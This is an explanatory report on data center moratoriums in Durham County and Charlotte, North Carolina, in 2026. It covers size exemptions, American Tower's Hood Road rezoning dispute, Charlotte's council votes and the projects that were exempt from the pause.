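Durham County probably has more data centers than the 14 that its tax office has confirmed. Deputy County Manager Maurice Jones estimated that there were between 15 and 20 in *From the Desk to the County Manager, August 28, 2026* (Jones, 2026). The numbers differ because the planning department had no record of some conversions and private server rooms are hard to spot from the street.

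The three data centers over 100,000 square feet include Dell's and a 242,000-square-foot facility near RTP that belongs to CyrusOne, an international developer. Measurement Inc., a Durham company that makes educational products, has one of the smallest, at 5,500 square feet. Jones classified most of the county's data centers as enterprise or edge facilities. INDY Week reported that owners renovated most of the 14 data centers in the early 2010s.

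Of Durham's 14 data centers, 11 are small enough that a company could still build one the same size during the pause, provided it met the other conditions. According to Jones, existing data centers also cannot expand beyond 100,000 total square feet, which would prevent Dell and CyrusOne from enlarging theirs.

### The case for the exemption, and the replies

Only two people spoke for the exemption on August 24: Scott Levitan, the outgoing president of the Research Triangle Foundation, which manages RTP, and Ramsay Ritchie, who represented the Durham Chamber of Commerce. They mainly argued that research companies need computers nearby to do their work. ABC11's *Durham County leaders weigh data center moratorium with exemptions through 2027* (2026) quoted a speaker who asked the board to pass the moratorium "as written" on behalf of RTP's 400 companies and 55,000 employees. Lee, the board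 chair, who works for the AI company Avalara, made a similar case.

The dispute that night was mostly about whether smaller data centers needed to wait. Neither Levitan nor Ritchie defended hyperscale data centers. Ritchie said the Chamber supported a moratorium on them and did not want Durham to become another Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. Levitan said there was no intention of bringing huge facilities to the region, and told INDY Week afterward that he shared the speakers' concerns.

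Of the 63 speakers at the hearing, 61 opposed the moratorium's exemptions, according to Sound Rivers' *Riverkeeper* (2026). Some wanted a 32-month moratorium with no exemptions. Opponents had held a rally beforehand, so the count is better evidence of how well they had organized than of what the whole county thought. But their objections were often specific. Emily Sutton, a farmer in the north of the county, had gotten through the drought with help from a 1,000-gallon cistern that the county helped pay for. *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers* (Platt, 2026) reported that she did not want to compete with data centers for land. Pablo Friedman, a former city council candidate, argued that data centers were raising residents' electricity costs.

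Allam disagreed with RTP's representatives about how much a delay mattered. She said a nine-month delay would cost a company money, while the effects on residents' health and finances could "last a lifetime", according to WFAE. That is a good argument for pausing anything likely to cause lasting harm, but it's less persuasive as an objection to a 3,000-square-foot server building, unless a building that small would cause the harms she described. A stronger objection is that the county was exempting small data centers before it had finished studying them, so it didn't yet know which ones were harmless.

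Opponents also suspected that the commissioners had written the exemption for particular companies. Krop said the audience learned at the meeting that two data center proposals, together exceeding 100,000 square feet, were already in progress in the county. She thought the board had made up its mind before the hearing and had written the moratorium to accommodate the two projects, which she described as catering to "Big Tech". Supporters of the exemptions would dispute that description, but INDY Week reported that they described the exemptions as designed for a narrow set of companies already developing new campuses in the area.

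If that was the purpose, the exemption is broader than it needed to be. Durham County could have exempted only the proposals then in progress, as many local governments in North Carolina have done for projects already in permitting or construction. Instead, any company can now propose a data center that meets the conditions, even if it had no plans for one before August. The county's staff did want to leave room for such companies, but the argument for doing so depends on small data centers having a low impact in general, which opponents of the exemption doubted.

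### Is floor area the right threshold?

The county's staff had first considered a limit in megawatts but rejected it as hard to enforce, because the county has no legal authority to regulate electricity use and no access to usage figures. Larissa Williamson, the county attorney, repeated the concern at the meeting when the commissioners discussed having applicants certify their electrical load. She did not know how the county would check that a data center was using only the amount it had certified.

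Floor area is much easier to check, because an applicant has to submit building plans and an inspector can measure the finished building. An owner can also install more powerful servers years later without enlarging the building, so a data center that met a power limit when it opened might later exceed it. A power limit was still possible. Three days after the county's vote, Cary adopted a moratorium that exempts only data centers under 1 MW. Durham County could also have asked applicants how much power they had requested from Duke Energy, which would at least have given staff a figure to compare with the certified one.

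Haw River Assembly argued that floor area is a poor measure of a data center's effect on a river, because water use depends on power and cooling design. Its example was a densely packed building of 99,000 square feet with evaporative cooling, which could use far more water than an air-cooled one twice as large. The general point is right, but the example doesn't fit the county's final rules well, because a building cooled by evaporation would probably fail the closed-loop condition, which the group did not discuss. A data center that circulates water past its servers in a closed loop but uses evaporation outside to get rid of the heat might still qualify, depending on how the county applies the condition.

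Krop objected to closed-loop cooling itself. She told the commissioners that these systems can leak and often contain chemicals that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. When operators flush the water out, treatment plants may not remove all of the chemicals before it reaches a river. Her argument suggests that the county should know what is in the discharge before approving closed-loop systems, though it doesn't show that they use as much water as evaporative ones. Haw River Assembly also asked for disclosure of what is in the discharge, and said the county did not require small facilities to disclose their expected water use. That conflicts with INDY Week's account of Allam's amendment.

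Krop also warned that a building of 100,000 square feet could draw 100 MW, two and a half times what it would draw at the highest density on Charlotte's list. Even at that density, it would draw about 40 MW, which is a lot of power for an exempt building. *Defining Data Centers* (2026), from Central Pines Regional Council, the Triangle's regional planning body, puts older hyperscale data centers at 20 to 50 MW and new requests for AI campuses at 300 to 1,000 MW. The county's limit should keep out the new campuses, which need far more space, but it might still allow a building that uses as much power as an older hyperscale data center.

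A developer might also try to divide a large campus into several buildings just under the limit, as Haw River Assembly warned. County staff wrote the limit for "projects", and Jones referred to "total" square feet, so several buildings in a single application would probably count together. It's less clear whether the county would combine buildings if a developer filed separate applications, or if two companies built next to each other. The two proposals that Krop mentioned would exceed the limit only if the county combined them.

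Haw River Assembly wanted the county to replace the floor-area test with limits on water withdrawals and electrical load. The water limit would be easier to enforce because utilities meter the water they sell, but it would not address noise or electricity, and a private well would need its own meter. The floor-area test is rough but defensible for a nine-month pause if the county also applies the cooling and backup conditions strictly. It would work less well for permanent rules, since developers would have years to design around it.

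### How does the city's exemption compare?

The city exempts equipment only if it is "incidental and subordinate" to the property's main use, in the wording INDY Week quoted. As under the exemption Charlotte's staff proposed, a hospital could add a server room for its own records, but a company could not put up a small building and rent server space to others. Outside the city limits, the county would allow that building if it met the conditions on size, cooling and power.

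Environmental groups sometimes left out the exemption when they described the city's pause. Sound Rivers, for example, said it halted "all new data-center development and expansion projects". That is close to true for buildings used mainly for data processing, but it omits the exempt server rooms. Unlike the county's exemption, the city's has no reported conditions on cooling or diesel generators. This is unlikely to make much difference, because a small server room would rarely need a lot of either.

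The city's pause is stricter for most companies, while the county's covers RTP. The same planning staff have to apply both. On September 8, residents returned to ask the commissioners to pause smaller data centers as well, according to ABC11's *Durham residents call for stricter data center pause* (2026). St Dre told them that residents did not want RTP to become "the Silicon Valley of the South" and feared that highly paid technology workers would displace them. The commissioners did not discuss changing the moratorium.

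## What did American Tower want to build near Reedy Creek?

Charlotte's dispute over small data centers was mostly about one that American Tower wanted to build on Hood Road, in east Charlotte. In the fall of 2025, the company asked the city to rezone about 58 acres there (Rezoning Petition 2025-120) for a data center of no more than 40,000 square feet, beside a telecommunications tower it already operated. The project was the smallest of the four on Charlotte's June list, but thousands of people signed a petition against it.

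### The site and the plan

The property already has a wireless tower, an office and a small data storage facility. Collin Brown, the company's land-use attorney, told neighbors that the tower site was more than 40 years old. Reedy Creek Nature Preserve, which has fishing ponds and ten miles of trails, is about a mile away, according to WSOC-TV's *East Charlotte residents oppose new data center project*. The creek's floodplain covers part of the property, and there are houses next to the site.

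Most of the land is in a residential district, and the part around the tower is in an office district. The City of Charlotte's *Existing Zoning & Rezoning Request* (2026), a map from March, shows that American Tower wanted to change the office zoning to general commercial. The rest would stay residential, with conditions. American Tower's *Overall Rezoning Exhibit* (2026), the site plan it revised the same month, lists 12.4 acres for the commercial part and 45.7 for the residential part. News reports usually said the company would develop about 10 acres, the figure from its original request.

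Because this was a conditional rezoning, the plan's conditions would bind American Tower and any later owner unless the city approved a change.

| Subject | Condition in the March 2026 plan |
|---|---|
| Use | Only offices, telecommunications and data storage, utility equipment and wireless equipment, plus accessory uses |
| Size | No more than 40,000 square feet of floor area |
| Height | No more than 40 feet |
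| Cooling | A closed-loop system for "primary cooling operations" |
| Landscaping | A 25-foot planted yard |
| Reedy Creek | The floodplain or a 100-foot buffer, whichever is larger, to go to Mecklenburg County or become a greenway easement (still under discussion) |
| Parkland | About 13 acres of possible public open space (still under discussion) |
| Noise | None |
| Power demand | None |
| Backup generators | None |

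The buffers were among the least settled parts of the plan. American Tower had committed to the planted yard but was still negotiating over the creek land and the park. The plan also states only that "no development is proposed" on the 45.7 residential acres, rather than prohibiting it. The effect is probably similar because the conditions tie construction to the plan, but a council that wanted to protect the land could have asked for firmer wording.

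A larger gap is that the conditions don't limit power. Charlotte's staff expected the data center to draw 3 MW, but if the company filled 40,000 square feet as densely as the Powerhouse campus, the building would draw roughly 10 to 16 MW. American Tower had not announced plans to do this. Still, a condition capping the building at 3 MW would barely have restricted the company if its own description was accurate. The same is true of a condition on noise. Charlotte's general noise ordinance would apply to the building, but neighbors had asked for more specific assurances, and the company and the council could still add them before a vote.

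### What did the neighbors ask?

Fifty residents joined a Zoom meeting about the project on December 1, 2025. The fullest account is American Tower's *Official Community Meeting Report*, which the company filed with the city in March 2026, so Brown's answers come from his own side's record.

Several residents worried that a larger data center would follow if the council approved this one. Brown replied that the plan capped the site at 40,000 square feet and that exceeding the cap would require another rezoning. He added that large AI data centers need much bigger facilities. Brown was right about the law, and a second rezoning would give neighbors another chance to object. But a future council could still approve the expansion, and Brown did not address the possibility of more powerful equipment in the same building.

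Some residents worried that the original request would open the entire property to commercial development. They wanted the back of the site to stay residential, with a condition against building there. Brown agreed that the company could make this change. The neighbors won their clearest concession in the March plan, which left that land in the residential district.

Residents also asked whether the data center would raise their utility bills or use a lot of water and energy. Brown said it would not be a large-scale facility and compared it to an IT room in an office building. That comparison understated the project's size. American Tower could have built a data center more than 13 times as large as Syngenta's in Durham County, which serves one company and is about 3,000 square feet. Brown said the company would commit to closed-loop cooling, which it later did, and promised to bring a technical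 expert to the next meeting.

His answer on home values was weaker. He said the existing tower had not changed nearby home prices and that preserving open space might help them. But a tower makes little noise and needs little cooling, so its effect on prices is poor evidence of how a data center would affect them.

Brown's best argument was that without the rezoning, a developer could build houses by right on the residential part, which would bring more traffic, add more children to local schools, and clear more of the habitat that residents wanted to protect. The data center would be mostly unstaffed, with access only from the existing driveway. The comparison with a new subdivision is fair, but many opponents were comparing the project with the property as it stood. American Tower also had not announced any plan to sell the land for houses.

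Charlotte's 2040 policy map gave opponents some support because it recommends a residential neighborhood for the site. Brown pointed out that the office zoning already conflicted with that recommendation, but commercial zoning would conflict with it too.

### Who heard about the meeting?

American Tower mailed notices to nearby property owners on November 21, ten days before the meeting. Rental companies, including Invitation Homes and Progress Residential, owned more than a dozen of the houses on its mailing list. The notices for those houses went to addresses in Arizona, California and other states, so tenants beside the site may never have seen them.

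The company scheduled a second Zoom meeting for December 18, as Turner reported in *Real estate developer announces community meeting for proposed data center in east Charlotte*. But residents at an April protest said they had heard nothing from American Tower. One of them, April Alexander, objected to "people not having a say" but said talking with the developers about protections would ease some of her concerns, according to WFAE's *East Charlotte residents protest data center development during rezoning hearing*. The company may have met its formal duty to notify owners without reaching many of the people who would live near the building.

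### The company's case

Brown said the data center would store data for wireless carriers and for small and medium-sized businesses. In a statement to WSOC-TV, American Tower said schools, healthcare providers and public safety organizations would also benefit. It argued that one shared building could replace many separate server rooms and use less energy overall. That is plausible, since small server rooms often have inefficient cooling, but the company did not say how many rooms it expected to replace.

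The exemption that Charlotte's staff proposed for internal server rooms would not cover a shared building like this one, even if the building replaced ten separate server rooms and used less energy than they did. The distinction avoids disrupting ordinary businesses, but it is not based on environmental harm.

American Tower's main argument was that the building would be about 2% of the size of a hyperscale data center and use about 2% of the power. Both figures are reasonably accurate when compared with the two hyperscale campuses planned in Charlotte. The building would have 2% to 3% of their data center floor space and, at 3 MW, 1% or less of their power demand.

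The company also said its cooling would use 99.99% less water per day than a hyperscale facility, or about 100 gallons if that facility used a million. In the same sentence, it said the cooling system would not draw from the local water supply at all. Either way the amount would be small, but the plan requires closed-loop cooling only for "primary" operations and sets no limit on water use.

Other parts of the statement were also more reassuring than the plan. The company described one-story modules and cooling noise "comparable to standard office systems". The plan does not mention noise, and it would allow a building 40 feet tall, which is more than one story usually requires.

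The data center's small size also does not resolve the objection that it belongs somewhere else. An online petition, *Stop the Data Center in East Charlotte's Backyard*, argued that the company should build in an industrial or commercial corridor. American Tower had an obvious reason to prefer Hood Road, where it already owned the land and the tower, but its customers had less reason to care about the location. Edge data centers need to be fairly close to their users, but a signal can cross a city by fiber-optic cable in less than a thousandth of a second, so a building in one of Charlotte's industrial districts could probably serve most customers equally well.

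### How did the opposition grow?

The Charlotte branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation led the campaign against the rezoning. Jeffrey Shen (spelled "Chen" by WFAE), a party member who lives near Hood Road, helped organize it. He told WSOC-TV that data centers raise utility bills and that their cooling systems contain toxic chemicals that could leak into the neighborhood and the preserve. Closed-loop cooling would not resolve his concern about leaks, and the site plan did not restrict what the coolant could contain.

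PSL's petition had over 3,200 signatures when WSOC-TV reported on it before the hearing scheduled for April 20. Turner's *Company behind controversial new data center in east Charlotte pushes back public hearing* reported over 4,000 by April 17. The petition had nearly 6,000 by May 26, when protesters held up pages of signatures outside the government center before the citywide moratorium hearing, according to WHQR's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026). Liberation News' *People’s Movement Passes a Data Center Moratorium in Charlotte, North Carolina*, the party's own account, put the final number above 6,000.

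None of these counts shows where the signers live. Shen called the opposition "overwhelming", and it may have been, but 6,000 signatures from across Charlotte or beyond would not establish that it was overwhelming around Hood Road. PSL did organize door-knocking near the site, according to The Charlotte Post (2026), and Liberation News said organizers and residents had knocked on hundreds of doors. The Post also described the data center as already under construction, although American Tower still did not have the rezoning it needed.

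Far fewer people protested than signed the petition. About 15 gathered outside the government center on April 20, even though American Tower had already asked the council to postpone the hearing. Signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest on a Monday evening, so the petition is better evidence of how widely the campaign spread than of how strongly people felt.

*Stop the Data Center in East Charlotte's Backyard*, a separate and much smaller petition with 626 signatures, cited an earlier one with more than 3,100. It made more specific requests, asking the company to disclose the data center's power demand in megawatts, its water use, the noise at the property line and the effect on utility bills. The organizers noted that "2% of the power" of a hyperscale facility is not a figure in megawatts. By June 1, Charlotte's staff had listed the project at 3 MW, but the site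 plan still did not resolve the question about noise.

That petition was less accurate about the land. It described a company "quietly acquiring" 58 acres and changing them from office and neighborhood use to commercial, but a tower had stood there for decades, and by March the company was asking for commercial zoning on only about a fifth of the land.

The opponents wanted different outcomes. PSL wanted a statewide ban on data center construction and presented the campaign as part of a struggle against capitalism. Alexander wanted safeguards. Dimple Ajmera, an at-large council member who lives near the site, according to Government Technology, asked for a pause on data center requests in residential areas and said her position was "not about being anti-growth".

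Some residents had more personal reasons. Nia Anderson, who lives half a mile from the site, feared the project could affect her groundwater. She asked who would help pay the thousands of dollars it would cost to connect her home to the public water line. A requirement to test nearby wells might help someone in her position, but a cap on floor area would not.

WHQR observed that the project had become a focus for fears about hyperscale data centers, although it was far too small to be one. The approval process may explain much of this. American Tower's was the only one of the four projects that the council could still refuse, so residents worried about much larger data centers had no other vote to try to influence. The project also had a hearing date that opponents could organize around.

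### The postponed hearing

In December, Brown had said the public hearing could take place in January 2026 and the council could decide in February, but the hearing was set for April 20. Shortly before that date, American Tower asked to move it to May 18, and a city official said the company wanted more time to meet with residents. On May 18, the hearing was moved again, to June, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte data center public hearing delayed*. A legal notice from the City of Charlotte (2026) gave the new date as June 15.

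The council adopted its moratorium a week before that hearing. On June 12, WSOC-TV's *Charlotte delays data center hearing after 150‑day moratorium* (2026) reported that the city would not consider the proposal until after November 5. In October, the council extended the pause to October 18, 2027, as Turner reported.

The petition therefore remains on hold in early December 2026. The council has neither approved nor rejected it, and American Tower is not known to have withdrawn it. In their June slides, staff of the City of Charlotte (2026) said the project could continue through rezoning once the moratorium ends. It would still need its public hearing, and the council could reject it or ask for stricter conditions based on what the city has learned by then.

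American Tower handled a similar dispute in Indianapolis differently. It proposed a 20,000-square-foot data center, half the size of the one in Charlotte, at a tower site in a wooded residential area. According to Mirror Indy (2026), the company withdrew its rezoning request in February 2026 after learning that the city was revising its rules, and said it would consider reapplying once the new rules were in place.

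Brown had expected construction of the Hood Road data center to finish in mid-2028, a little over two years after the earliest possible council decision. If the moratorium lasts its full term and construction takes as long as he estimated, it could not open until about 2030.

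## How did Charlotte come to vote for 150 days?

On April 27, 2026, six weeks before it voted unanimously for a moratorium, Charlotte's council rejected council member Dimple Ajmera's proposal to schedule a public hearing on data centers. The council split 5–5, and Mayor Vi Lyles, who votes only to break ties, voted no, according to Government Technology's *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor's Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium*.

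Those who explained a no vote mostly wanted more information first. Lyles said she did not "feel comfortable talking about something without having some research". Ed Driggs, who represents part of south Charlotte, called a pause "the right thing" but said the council did not know its implications or which projects were in progress. Kimberly Owens, also from south Charlotte, doubted the policy itself. She said a moratorium "really sends a message" and thought pushing data centers "offshore" could be riskier for residents than putting them in suitable places. Dante Anderson, Malcolm Graham and James Mitchell also voted no.

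Joi Mayo, LaWana Mayfield, JD Mazuera Arias and Victoria Watlington voted with Ajmera, and Renee Johnson was absent. Mazuera Arias, whose east Charlotte district includes the Hood Road site, said he was "deeply frustrated". He had asked the city attorney about data centers when he took office in December, and Mayfield had raised the subject in 2023. But city staff had only recently begun serious work on it, and Lyles said their recommendations were three to six months away.

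### Why council members felt pressed

Developers could build data centers of any size by right, without a council vote, in eight of Charlotte's zoning districts, including next to homes and in Uptown, the city's central business district, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium*. Council member Ajmera counted nine districts in Donovan's *Debate over data center impact heats up at Charlotte City Council meeting*, and council member Mazuera Arias counted seven in Ramsey's *Charlotte halts new data center construction, joining growing group in NC*.

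"There are no guardrails," Ajmera said in Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* (2026). That was true of the by-right districts, but the council had approved both of the city's hyperscale campuses through conditional rezonings in 2023 and 2025. Antoinette Mingo, who lives in University City, where developers are building the Powerhouse campus, told Axios that residents "really didn't have a say in this". But Mayfield said in North Carolina Construction News' *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day moratorium on data centers* that in 2023 "we didn't hear from the community". Both accounts could be true if few residents knew about the rezoning. The by-right rules mattered less for those two campuses than for the next one, whose developer might choose land that needed no rezoning.

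By early May, Durham and Apex had adopted pauses and the petition against the Hood Road project had nearly 5,000 signatures, adding to the pressure on Charlotte. Ajmera also raised environmental justice, arguing that companies were concentrating data centers in "the crescent", the arc of lower-income neighborhoods around the city's center.

### The May 11 meeting

City staff briefed the council on May 11 and supplied some of the information Lyles and Driggs had wanted. They said one data center under construction near University Place could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns*. Mayfield said the council still needed to know "what is the cost to residents" of hosting data centers, and wanted companies to cover it. Duke Energy was invited to the meeting but did not attend.

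Some members were wary of a lawsuit because Eco TIP West had sued Chatham County over its moratorium less than three weeks earlier. The state's down-zoning law was also a bigger obstacle for Charlotte than for most places, because the city's code already allowed data centers in named districts. Mazuera Arias replied that "legal risk should not take precedence over human risk". A pause on new applications was much easier to defend against a lawsuit than a halt to permitted projects.

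Ajmera moved to schedule a public hearing, Driggs seconded the motion, and the council approved it unanimously, according to the meeting record in tldrgov's *City Council Business Meeting* (2026). Driggs had voted against a hearing two weeks earlier, objecting to the process rather than to the idea of a pause. The city needed two weeks to give notice, so it could not have held a hearing before May 11 even if the April motion had passed. The April defeat therefore probably delayed the hearing by only about two weeks.

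### Why 150 days?

Ajmera had asked for 90 days. WSOC-TV reported after the May 11 meeting that the city had recommended 150. City attorney Andrea Leslie-Fite had told the council in April that a moratorium should last the "least restrictive amount of time possible", so staff had to justify the longer period.

They gave only a general reason, that they needed time for research and consultation. But Lyles estimated that staff recommendations would take three to six months, which suggests why 90 days would have been too short. Even on the fastest schedule, the recommendations would have arrived as the pause was ending, before the council could hold a hearing and vote on any new rules. A pause of 150 days, or about five months, would give the council time to act if staff finished early, but not if they took the full six months.

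Staff probably did not base the 150 days on the city's later schedule, which has a research phase to August 22 and an equally long rule-writing phase to November 5. When the city first published its answers to common questions about the moratorium in June, it described a working group of city and county staff but did not mention the phases.

The second phase left only 75 days to turn the research into legal language, hear from the public and adopt the result, and staff did not plan to bring recommended actions to the council's committee until late summer. Any serious delay would have meant either letting the pause expire without new rules or asking for an extension. The council approved an extension in October.

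### The May 26 hearing

About 50 people rallied outside the government center before the hearing, some with signs calling for a "ban". Robert Dawkins, political director of the advocacy group Action NC, had more limited demands. He wanted the city to require data centers to generate renewable energy on site, strictly limit their water use, and require community benefits agreements, in which developers make commitments to the surrounding neighborhood.

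Thirty-six people spoke inside, and only five did not support a moratorium, according to Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers As City Moves Toward Moratorium*, citing the Charlotte Ledger, a local business newsletter. WHQR counted at least three opponents. The counts may differ because the outlets treated neutral speakers differently. In WFAE's *Speakers at public hearing mostly in favor of data center moratorium* (2026), the Ledger's Ashley Fahey said about five people spoke "either neutrally or against", many from the real estate industry. The audience shouted at and booed opponents, one of whom struggled to be heard.

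City staff recorded nine areas of concern: water use and the discharge of warm water, energy use, urban heat, noise, groundwater contamination, light pollution, environmental justice, decommissioning (what happens to a building and its equipment after the operator leaves), and artificial intelligence itself.

**Water.** Charlotte was under drought restrictions, and Catawba Riverkeeper Brandon Jones warned that data centers could "decrease our ability to respond to drought". He also complained that companies disclose too little about their water use. Other speakers mentioned a data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, that had used 30 million gallons without paying, while nearby residents had low water pressure. That case shows the need for accurate metering but is poor evidence of how much water a typical data center uses. Several speakers wanted the city to require closed-loop cooling.

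Some of the energy figures given at the hearing were too high. Donovan reported that one resident said a 300 MW campus would use enough energy for a city of 750,000 people. Axios had published a similar figure, but it was 750,000 homes for one gigawatt (1,000 MW). At that rate, 300 MW would supply about 225,000 homes, or somewhat over half a million people. Another speaker said the Moore's Chapel campus would grow from 400 MW to 750 MW, but the city's list gives only 400 MW. Even at the lower figures, the campuses would add a very large demand for electricity.

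**Heat, noise and other effects on neighbors.** Mingo spoke about the heat from data centers. Others cited noise, bright lights, traffic, diesel exhaust from backup generators and the strain of living beside a large campus. Nia Anderson, who lives near Hood Road, asked about her groundwater. A city can try to limit most of these effects through its development rules, for example by requiring buffers or shielded lights.

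Educators described their struggles with AI in the classroom. A moratorium in Charlotte could do little about that, because students can use AI systems that run in other states.

Speakers also disagreed about how far the city should go. Tina Shull, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, wanted to "make a new plan for data centers entirely", with the moratorium and an environmental impact assessment as first steps. Kasey Moraveck, an attorney with the Southern Environmental Law Center, proposed the narrower step of treating hyperscale data centers as a new industrial use and requiring a special use permit for each. Residents would then get a hearing even where a project needed no rezoning.

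### The case against a pause

Collin Brown, American Tower's attorney, told the council that data centers "are becoming just like utilities and roads". Bobbi Jo Lazarus, who spoke for real estate developers, said Charlotte should not step backward on infrastructure that supports "modern business education and innovation", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Charlotte Residents weigh in on proposed data center moratorium*. Few people could do without data centers entirely, but governments plan where roads and utilities go, so Brown's comparison also supports giving the city more say over where companies build data centers.

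The opponents had a stronger argument about size. They said people were applying facts about hyperscale data centers to much smaller ones, and the Hood Road dispute was some evidence of this. Supporters could reply that Charlotte's code did not distinguish between the two, as Ajmera had pointed out. That gap in the code was a reason to write better rules, but not to pause data centers of every size, as Cary later showed by exempting small facilities.

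Opponents also wanted the city to work with the industry on standards before it stopped development. But developers could have filed by-right projects under the old rules in the meantime. The environmental group Sustain Charlotte argued in *Charlotte Needs Time to Get Data Center Policy Right* that without a pause "more projects could advance" before the city had clear policies. The city could also work with the industry during a pause.

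Larry Shaheen, a commercial real estate lawyer, told the council that it could not stop projects already under construction or change certain zoning classifications. The crowd booed, but he was right about construction. His second objection, about down-zoning, is a more serious problem for supporters, though the council could use the moratorium to find out which rules the law allowed.

Shaheen also said data centers would bring "a significant amount of tax revenue". Bruce Thompson, a lawyer at Parker Poe, expanded on the economic argument in WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026), published on the day of the hearing. He called a moratorium a "time out" that lets officials gather information, but warned that it could send a "bad signal" to developers. He said North Carolina's 18-month moratorium on wind energy in 2017 had led companies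 to look at other states. After the vote, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, similarly told Carolina Public Press that local moratoriums signal that an area is "closed for business".

With the extension, Charlotte's pause could last about 16 months, almost as long as the 18-month wind moratorium. That weakens the argument, reasonable in May, that 150 days was far shorter and that most large projects take years to build.

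### From the June 1 committee to the June 8 vote

On June 1, staff took the proposal to the council's Transportation, Planning and Development Committee. Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig said that once the moratorium began, "we will not be accepting any more applications" (Anderson, 2026, *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium*). The city's Office of Sustainability would lead the research with planners, lawyers, Charlotte Water and county public health staff. Council members asked about the effect on the city's energy goals and the difference between edge and hyperscale data centers, but the proposal still covered both types.

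Supporters held a press conference three days later. By then, council members mainly disagreed about whether the pause should go beyond new applications. Some also wanted to freeze projects that already had permits, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026). Watlington opposed this in a video posted on June 7, because taxpayers would have to pay if developers sued. She wanted to use the 150 days to gather evidence on whether hyperscale data centers pose an imminent threat to public health and safety.

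Proof of an imminent threat would let the city override the exemptions for approved projects. With her wording, Watlington left that option open without asking the council to act before it had evidence.

On June 8, the council voted unanimously for the pause. The city would stop accepting, processing and approving data center applications until November 5 or, under the terms staff had presented on June 1, until the council adopted data center standards, whichever came first. Staff would study electricity costs, water, noise, appearance and where companies should be allowed to build, according to Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* (2026).

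Members from both sides of the April vote described the pause as a way to learn. Dante Anderson, who had voted against the hearing, said "we are learning as we go". In Bisnow's *Charlotte Approves 150-Day Pause On New Data Center Projects*, Mayo said the debate was "not about being for or against innovation". Ajmera wrote in *Why Charlotte Pressed Pause on Data Centers* that the question was whether the city had the right policies to manage data centers, not "whether data centers are good or bad".

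Others already had firmer views. Mayfield wanted future data centers only in industrial zones, with buffers from homes, schools and senior communities, and suggested limiting the centers' access to city water. Mazuera Arias argued that if the city asked residents to save water in a drought, it should hold corporations "to the same standard", according to Sustain Charlotte's *City Council Approves Temporary Data Center Moratorium*. He and others urged the audience to press the state legislature for more local control.

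The crowd booed when council members mentioned the growing popularity of AI, but cheered the vote. Dana Alhasan of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which ran the campaign against the Hood Road project, credited public pressure, telling Carolina Public Press, "It really was the people." The campaign probably helped turn a 5–5 split into a unanimous vote, but Mayfield and Mazuera Arias had raised the issue before the petition became well known. The staff briefing also gave hesitant members a reason to change their votes.

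### What planners and developers made of it

The moratorium was believed to be Charlotte's first citywide pause on new development, at least in modern history, according to the Charlotte Ledger article *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (Fahey, 2026). Several nearby towns and counties already had moratoriums, but often for reasons such as a shortage of wastewater capacity. In Charlotte, the idea had been so unwelcome that Johnson used to call it "the 'm word'".

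Rob Nanfelt, who heads the Real Estate and Building Industry Coalition, did not object to a task force that would advise the city on regulations, but he worried about "the intentions of whatever the next step is" and thought the council was becoming "very anti-business". He pointed to the April zoning meeting, where members had moved to deny two rezonings that included affordable or workforce housing, though both passed. On the night of the moratorium vote, the council also voted 10–1 to approve $3.9 million in incentives for two companies, which is hard to reconcile with a general turn against business.

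Douglas Welton, who chairs the city's planning commission, was also surprised by the April motions. In six years on zoning committees, he had seen only three rezonings denied, and he thought the council was splitting into factions, some more favorable to growth than others. But he attributed the moratorium mainly to fear of data centers, and said it would be unwise to halt development whenever the council did not understand something. He did not rule out more moratoriums.

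Liz Morrell, who directs public policy research at the Charlotte Urban Institute, also thought data centers were a special case. She would be surprised if the council paused other kinds of development, though it now had a precedent for doing so. Fahey noted that local politicians were also looking ahead to a competitive mayoral race in 2027, in which influential Democratic groups could reward skepticism toward corporations.

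Dawkins, whose group had rallied for the moratorium, told Fahey that Action NC did not oppose data centers outright. He wanted more protection for the communities around them. He also wanted to revisit "a lot of things" in the city's development code, which is close to what Nanfelt feared.

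## Which Charlotte projects did the pause stop?

The moratorium stopped only the smallest of the four data center projects that Charlotte's staff knew of when the council voted. The table lists the projects as staff presented them to a council committee on June 1, a week before the vote.

| Project | Type | Data center floor area | Expected power | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AREP Powerhouse | Hyperscale | 1,250,100 sq. ft. | 300–500 MW | Exempt | Conditional zoning approved in 2023 |
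| Digital Moore's Chapel | Hyperscale | 2,340,000 sq. ft., plus 224,000 of offices | 400 MW | Exempt | Conditional zoning approved in 2025 |
| Digital Uptown | Colocation | 165,000 sq. ft. | 12 MW | Exempt | By-right project in permitting |
| American Tower | Edge | Up to 40,000 sq. ft. | 3 MW | Paused | Rezoning not yet approved |

The three exempt projects would together draw 712 to 912 MW, compared with 3 MW for American Tower's. The pause therefore stopped about 0.3% to 0.4% of the listed projects' power demand and about 1% of their data center floor space. These are planning figures, but likely corrections would not change the result much. The estimate for Powerhouse alone has a range of 200 MW, more than 60 times American Tower's demand.

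Some published accounts got the exemptions wrong. Sustain Charlotte wrote that all four projects would probably be exempt because their developers had submitted complete applications. The Real Deal's *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days* (2026) reported that the moratorium would apply to the first phase of Powerhouse. The city's list contradicts both, and Axios also reported that the first phase was exempt.

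### Why were three projects exempt?

The two hyperscale campuses had vested rights under the conditional rezonings that the council had already approved.

The council approved Powerhouse 7–2 in September 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics. City staff had raised concerns about noise and environmental effects and asked for more information on how the developer would reduce them, but eventually recommended approval. Residents raised many of the same concerns in 2026, when it was too late for an ordinary moratorium to stop the campus.

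The 2023 vote may also have allowed a larger campus than the one on the city's June list. Town Lane and PowerHouse Data Centers (2024), the partners that bought the land, announced five buildings with 2.5 million square feet, twice the floor area on the list. The city's figure may cover only the first phase. The rezoning plan the City of Charlotte approved covers the whole site of about 124 acres, so later phases would probably be exempt from the pause too.

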